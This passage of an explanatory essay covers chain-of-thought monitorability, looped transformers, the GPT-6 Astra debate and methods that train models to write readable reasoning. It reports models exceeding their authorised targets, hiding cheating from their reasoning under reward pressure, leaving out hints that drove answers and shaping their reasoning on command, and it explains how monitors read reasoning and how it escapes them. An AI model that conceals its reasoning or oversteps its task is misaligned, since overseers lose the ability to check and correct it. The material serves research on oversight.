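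Tools applied after training would avoid most of this cost. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons of ordinary dense language models describe the models' calculations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do, and used this finding to trace circuits in those models. Even Leo Gao, whose own work relies on special training, calls the cost "terrible" in a comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He describes the need for such training as a downside that he accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

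Rudin objects to such tools because an explanation added afterwards can differ from what the model does. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. Similarly, when Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird concepts from a standard network after training, they got 9% of them wrong, compared with about 3% in the bottleneck models. Automated scores may not reveal such errors. Mack and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well on untrained networks with random parameters as on trained ones. Drori's results show that building a sparse model does not remove the risk either, since people still need a method to find its circuits.

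The studies of language models also did not test the designs with the people they are meant to help. Researchers judged clarity by the size of circuits, by automated scores and by their own reading. Of the designs compared here, only concept bottlenecks had a large trial with outside users, and those users did little better with concepts than with the answer alone. Using eight times the resources for training might be worthwhile if it let an owner correct a robot reliably, but these experiments do not measure that.

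A designer can make only part of a system understandable. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one only on a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception or refusal, with extra layers that translate between the two models. In early tests on code, changing one part of a sparse model and translating that change into a dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose a different quotation mark. A household robot could keep an ordinary network for gripping and stacking, and use a concept bottleneck only to decide what to discard. Its owner would then have a few concepts to check, such as "chipped" and "keepsake", before the robot threw anything away.

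## Readable reasoning as a limit on the design of deployed models

Researchers built concept bottlenecks and weight-sparse transformers to be readable. The chain of thought in widely used large language models is also partly readable, although nobody invented it for that purpose. If such a model ran the household robot, it might write "the teapot is chipped, so I'll discard it" before moving the arm, and the owner or a second program could step in. The model writes such text partly because of a limitation in its architecture. Removing that limitation may make the robot more capable but leave less of its reasoning to check.

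### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer turns each word of its input into a list of numbers and passes that list up through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using the previous layer's output for that word and for earlier words. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward through the text, but not back down. Once the list reaches the top, the model chooses the next word, which enters at the bottom as new input. A result from the top can reach the lower layers only through that word.

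Suppose a note lists ten times the contents of two shelves were swapped, and the robot has to work out where the glazed bowl ended up. The bowl's position after each swap depends on its position before it. If the network has four layers and each layer can follow one swap, it can follow four swaps before it has to produce a word. If it then writes "top shelf", it can start from there and follow four more, write the new position, and finish the last two. The owner can read both intermediate positions. If the first is wrong, the mistake happened in the first four swaps.

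A network with L layers can do at most L stages of calculation in a row for each word, but writing n intermediate words allows roughly n × L. Layers don't each do exactly one step, though, and networks find shortcuts.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. They add that people can understand this text by default. The architecture does not guarantee this, since a model could use words with private meanings, but training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. Models also often write out their reasoning when a task does not require it, but this tendency is less dependable.

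Researchers first asked models to reason in writing because it improved the answers. The training of reasoning models then rewarded the final answer and mostly left the reasoning alone, so models had no direct incentive to make it look harmless. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company recognised that this made the reasoning useful for monitoring while it was developing its first reasoning models. He writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview mainly to avoid later pressure to make the text presentable.

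### A request to weigh readability in design

The paper by Korbak and colleagues has about 40 authors, including Pachocki and researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They warned that several ordinary development decisions could make the chain of thought less useful. Longer reinforcement learning might let the text drift from normal language. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive. New architectures might let models do long reasoning in their internal numbers without needing to write it out.

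They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and use them in decisions about training and release. They also said that a developer whose new architecture has no readable reasoning should consider whether to go ahead with it, and explain the decision if it does. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier copy of the model.

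This is weaker than a design constraint such as a fire code, because a developer may trade readability for something else. Korbak and colleagues, for example, would let a developer use a training method that greatly improves a model's behaviour but makes its reasoning slightly harder to monitor. They also warn that a rule to preserve the chain of thought in its present form in every case could rule out safer methods.

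### How OpenAI scored monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a monitor, which is another language model, tries to work out something about a model's behaviour. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.
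- In a process test, experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work. The monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- In an outcome test, researchers already know some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

This resembles a test of simulatability, except that the reader is a machine and sees the reasoning. The score, which *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, calls g-mean², is

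share of real cases that the monitor catches × share of innocent cases that it clears.

If the monitor flags 80% of the answers that relied on a hint and passes 90% of those that did not, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A coin toss would score 0.25. A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, even if 95% of the answers did not rely on a hint and it is therefore right 95% of the time.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that wrote more were generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

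Some results were well below the average. Monitorability was very low on one test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user. The tests measured what a strong language model could extract from the reasoning, so they don't show that an owner reading it would do as well.

OpenAI improved monitorability by asking a model a follow-up question after it had answered and giving the monitor the new chain of thought. One such question was similar to "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" Giving the monitor the new chain of thought helped more than giving it only the model's reply. A developer can use this method only when an answer looks suspicious, so other answers aren't slowed down.

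### A smaller model that writes more

OpenAI also trained a family of models with different amounts of computing for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). The largest amount was about 100 times the smallest. Larger models had more and wider layers. OpenAI then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and compared the models' monitorability at equal levels of ability.

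A smaller model that reasons at length can do as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it tends to need more computing to run. If it needs a fifth as much computing per word but writes eight times as many words, for example, it uses 1.6 times as much computing in total. A developer who chooses the smaller model because it is easier to monitor accepts this extra computing or a slight loss of ability, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. This is a kind of interpretability tax, but choosing the smaller model requires no new architecture.

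OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium one did not fit the trend, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. The comparison also left out waiting time. A household robot that had to write eight times as much before acting would be too late to catch a falling bowl, though it would have time to write that much before throwing something away.

### Running the same layers twice

Designers can let a model do more between words by adding layers. A looped transformer gets a similar effect by using its existing layers again. In a model with 32 layers, the calculation for each word goes like this:

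1. The word's list of numbers passes through layers 1 to 32.
2. The model sends the result back to layer 1 without turning it into a word.
3. The result passes through the same 32 layers again.
4. The model uses the final result to choose the next word.

The second pass uses the same parameters as the first but starts from different numbers, so it can take the calculation further. If all the layers are the same size, the designs compare as follows:

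| | 32 layers run once | 32 layers run twice | 64 layers run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers to store | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Stages of calculation per word | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Computing per word, relative to the first | 1 | about 2 | about 2 |

Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a released model that runs 22 layers twice. A third pass improved it only slightly and slowed its training. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 stages.

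The table shows why looping does not by itself make a model harder to read than an ordinary model of the same depth. In the swapped-shelves example, four layers run twice can follow eight swaps, so the robot needs to write one intermediate position instead of two. An ordinary network with eight layers would do the same.

But a designer can increase the number of passes without adding parameters, and with three passes the robot could follow all ten swaps without writing anything. One research model that Raschka describes has two layers at the start, four that repeat, and two at the end. Users can set it to make 64 passes, for a total of 260 stages. Its accuracy on a test of common sense stopped improving after about eight passes, while mathematics and programming benefited from more. Another experiment found that looping left the amount a model could memorise almost unchanged but improved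 its answers to multi-step mathematics problems. The tasks that benefited most from looping are those for which an ordinary transformer most needs to write.

Looping also makes models cheaper to train. Raschka reports a September 2026 estimate that looped models need 6.8 to 18% less training computation than non-looped models to predict text equally well, when both use the same amount of computation per word.

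The August 2026 paper *Full-bandwidth transformer* describes a different design, which sends results directly from one word to the next. The model combines the word it has just written with the numbers from the top of its stack and feeds both in at the bottom. Results can therefore return to the lower layers without appearing in the text, and the hidden calculation is no longer limited to a fixed length per word. A model with a fixed number of loops, by contrast, still has to write out intermediate results when a problem is long enough.

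In Raschka's account of that paper, a billion-parameter model wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems when it could also use latent reasoning, and was at least as accurate. The difference disappeared after engineers trained the model to follow instructions. The experiment did not test whether the shorter text reflected the model's calculation less faithfully, or whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the text as much.

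### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, also called looping. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that Astra could work outside the sequential reasoning of other models. This description is misleading, because a looped transformer can still write a chain of thought, and Astra does.

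Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the calculation depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considers it very likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary model with twice as many layers. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary, treats the looping as established but says Astra uses only a small amount of it. It also reports that OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability has been minimal.

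Monitorability had nonetheless fallen, according to a chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the commentary quotes. On OpenAI's standard evaluations, Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Raschka attributes most of the difference to shorter, less informative text. The fall was uneven, and monitorability was still nearly perfect on some tests.

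OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. Low controllability is a good sign for monitoring, because text that a model cannot easily adjust is better evidence of how it reached its answer. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, reported a large improvement in behaviour. The company had built a new test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which its agents had acted outside their assignment. The test measures whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is very difficult or impossible:

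| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| Controlled its chain of thought when told to (texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, managed such control in only 1.7% of cases. The 48% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it has in normal use.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could do mathematics without writing out any reasoning. It measured the difficulty of problems by how long a person would need to solve them, and Astra's result was about 30 minutes. The commentary's prediction, based on Astra's general ability, was 5 to 9 minutes. The institute warned that the result might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

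### Better behaviour with less to read

OpenAI has a good argument that monitoring is only a means to an end. An owner would prefer a robot that never throws out a treasured teapot to one that throws it out after clearly saying it will. The system card calls a model's underlying alignment the main protection and monitoring an extra layer. In normal use, OpenAI's monitors also see a model's actions, and the commentary reports that monitors reading only actions worked better on Astra than before. When a task was too hard for Astra to do without writing, OpenAI could still see what the model was working on.

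The limit on depth strengthens this argument. If a model's calculation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, the extra depth can remove only about half of the writing that the model needs because it lacks depth. Developers have added layers to language models for years, and it would be odd to accept 64 layers run once but object to 32 run twice. Raschka also points out that strong models usually write less because they make fewer mistakes and need fewer second attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer.

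Critics answer that OpenAI relies on the chain of thought to judge whether a model is well behaved. According to the commentary, several of the system card's arguments for Astra's alignment depend on reading its reasoning. If that reasoning now reveals less, the absence of suspicious text is weaker evidence than it was for Sol. The objection does not apply in the same way to the 0% figure, which measures what Astra did. But that figure comes from one new test, and a model that behaves well on it can still behave badly elsewhere.

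The critics also worry about precedent. Developers can go from one pass to two with little loss of readability, and then from two to three in the same way. Looping saves money, and a company has less reason to protect readable reasoning if it believes its rival has already given it up. The commentary therefore calls on developers to prevent such a race, through binding rules if necessary. Pachocki shares part of this concern when he warns of "a race into unmonitorability", but he blames inaccurate reports about Astra rather than its design.

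A limit on depth would be easier to enforce than a general promise to keep reasoning readable, because an auditor could count layers and passes. But it would not limit how much a model can do in each layer, and OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to the model becoming more capable.

### Which design decisions reduce monitorability

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on the chain of thought than before. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and adjusting it. And they can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

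OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 10, 2026) examined the last two. It used ability without a chain of thought and controllability as proxies for monitorability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved ability without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

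The study measured pretraining by perplexity, which is calculated from the average logarithmic loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and improving that to one in five lowers it to 5. One plausible reason that lower perplexity brings more unwritten reasoning is that authors skip steps. To predict the last word of "after all those swaps, the bowl was on the bottom shelf", a model has to work out the swaps itself.

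draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together, and says that changes such as looping can add to the effect. This makes readability much harder to protect than a rule about architecture would suggest. A developer can give up looping and train an ordinary model at somewhat greater expense. Giving up better prediction would mean giving up much of what makes a new model better than the last.

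In the argument about Astra, the critics were right that architecture affects monitorability, and OpenAI was right that monitorability can fall without a change in architecture. The published findings do not show how much of Astra's decline came from its architecture and how much from other causes. The commentary argues that the decline was too large to come from greater ability alone, since it was well outside the earlier trend.

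The evidence on reinforcement learning is also mixed. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that it did little harm at the scale then in use. In March 2026 OpenAI called models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". According to the commentary, OpenAI's research at the time found that reinforcement learning lowered controllability, whereas the November study found that reinforcement learning can raise it. The effect may depend on the training material. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that early reinforcement learning made reasoning more monitorable with some training data but not with others, and that the diversity of the data mattered.

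### What happens when training rewards the text

A developer can also reduce monitorability by letting the reward depend on the chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run where this happened. During the run, the share of cheating that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent. In a similar run where the reward did not depend on the chain of thought, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

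A small amount of such training may do less harm. OpenAI found it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on their monitorability. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence had removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

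Rewarding only the answers does not fully protect the reasoning either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that pressure on the answers can affect the reasoning. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to do the same with its reasoning, because the same network writes both. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the preceding reasoning. The paper offers a remedy for each, but developers have to know about the problem to apply them.

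### Readable text that leaves out the cause

Even without such pressure, a clear chain of thought may not explain an answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting that B is correct, and select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. Sometimes the model writes a sensible argument for B without mentioning the hint. Someone who read only the argument would not know that the hint had led the model to choose B.

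Dhoot repeated an earlier experiment of this kind on 11 models from six families. Models often used simple hints without acknowledging them, and unfaithful reasoning occurred mostly on easy tasks. This fits Korbak and colleagues' account of working memory, because a model that can do a task between one word and the next does not need to write out any of the calculation.

A decision that takes a robot very little reasoning can still matter to its owner. The robot might decide to discard a chipped teapot before it writes anything, then write a plausible justification. A mistake in following a list of ten swaps would do less harm, but the robot's written reasoning is more likely to show where it went wrong. As models improve, they will need very little reasoning for more tasks.

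Measurements of the reasoning text alone can miss cases where the text doesn't affect the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy-to-apply method in which a language model grades two properties. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. An argument for B that omits the hint could get full marks for both. Researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes too, much as they gave the robot RT-H a different phrase to see whether its arm followed it.

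### Training for monitorability

Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for writing reasoning from which its answer can be predicted. For each prompt, the model produces several pairs of a reasoning text and an answer. The method then calculates how likely each answer would have been after each of the texts. The reward for a pair is

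(1 / length of the answer) × [ln(probability of the answer after its own text) − ln(average probability of the answer after all the texts)].

Suppose the robot's answer is the single word "discard". The word has a probability of 80% after the robot's own text, "the teapot is chipped", and 20% after each of three other texts. The average over the four texts is 35%, so the reward is ln(0.80/0.35) = 0.83. If the robot's text had been "I will deal with this sensibly", and the answer had been equally likely after all four texts, the reward would have been zero.

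A model could earn this reward by inventing a code, like the teacher and learner who agree that mentioning bowl 612 reveals the dividing line. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model's answers after any given text can differ from the original model's. This discourages the model from giving old words new meanings. They also stop rewarding improvements in the most informative quarter of the texts, so that training concentrates on the rest. The method needs no monitor or list of bad behaviours, so it does not train the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

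In one experiment, they first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write less. A language model's combined rating of legibility and coverage on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered part of the loss while keeping most of the reduction in length:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Reduction in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
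| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The training questions came from the same collection as the science test, which may explain why recovery was greatest on that test. These ratings also have the same weakness as any measure based only on the text.

A second experiment used a stricter measure. The researchers started with a small program-writing model that had learned to leave its cheating out of its reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, which still left most of it undetected. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write texts of the same length without the new reward raised detection only to 3.9%, so the improvement came from what the text contained.

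The result weakens the idea that capable models must become unreadable, because developers can train for readability instead of waiting to see how much remains. It does not show that the method would work on a model like Astra, which can do far more without writing out its reasoning. If a model doesn't need the text to reach its answer, training can make the text predict the answer better without making the model use it. Anwar and colleagues did find that their training made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning, though in much weaker models.

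Pachocki suggests another approach, training monitors that read a model's internal numbers as well as its text. These monitors could detect some of what the text leaves out, but an owner would have to trust their interpretation.

### What developers could disclose

People outside a company can't judge a trade-off between ability and readability unless the company publishes measurements. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater control over its chain of thought than any later model tested, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not exist yet. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made measurement tools easier to get by releasing most of OpenAI's test data and the code for calculating g-mean².

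The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers create and publish standard evaluations. The forum is an industry body, so this is a voluntary norm. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* goes further, recommending that developers give outside researchers access to chains of thought and report four indicators: whether the text is natural language, whether it is faithful, how much monitors detect, and how much the text helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four.

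Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice turns the 2025 request for monitorability reports into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Winter (2026) makes a legal case for keeping systems open to scrutiny in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. If a robot destroys someone's property, a record of its reasoning could help to establish why, provided the record reflects what caused the robot's action.

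draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without writing, as OpenAI has done. That would show how much readability each improvement in pretraining uses up. For looping, the most useful figure would be a comparison at equal ability between models that run their layers once, twice and more often. It would give developers a measured reason to stop at a particular number of passes, and give outsiders a way to check whether they had.
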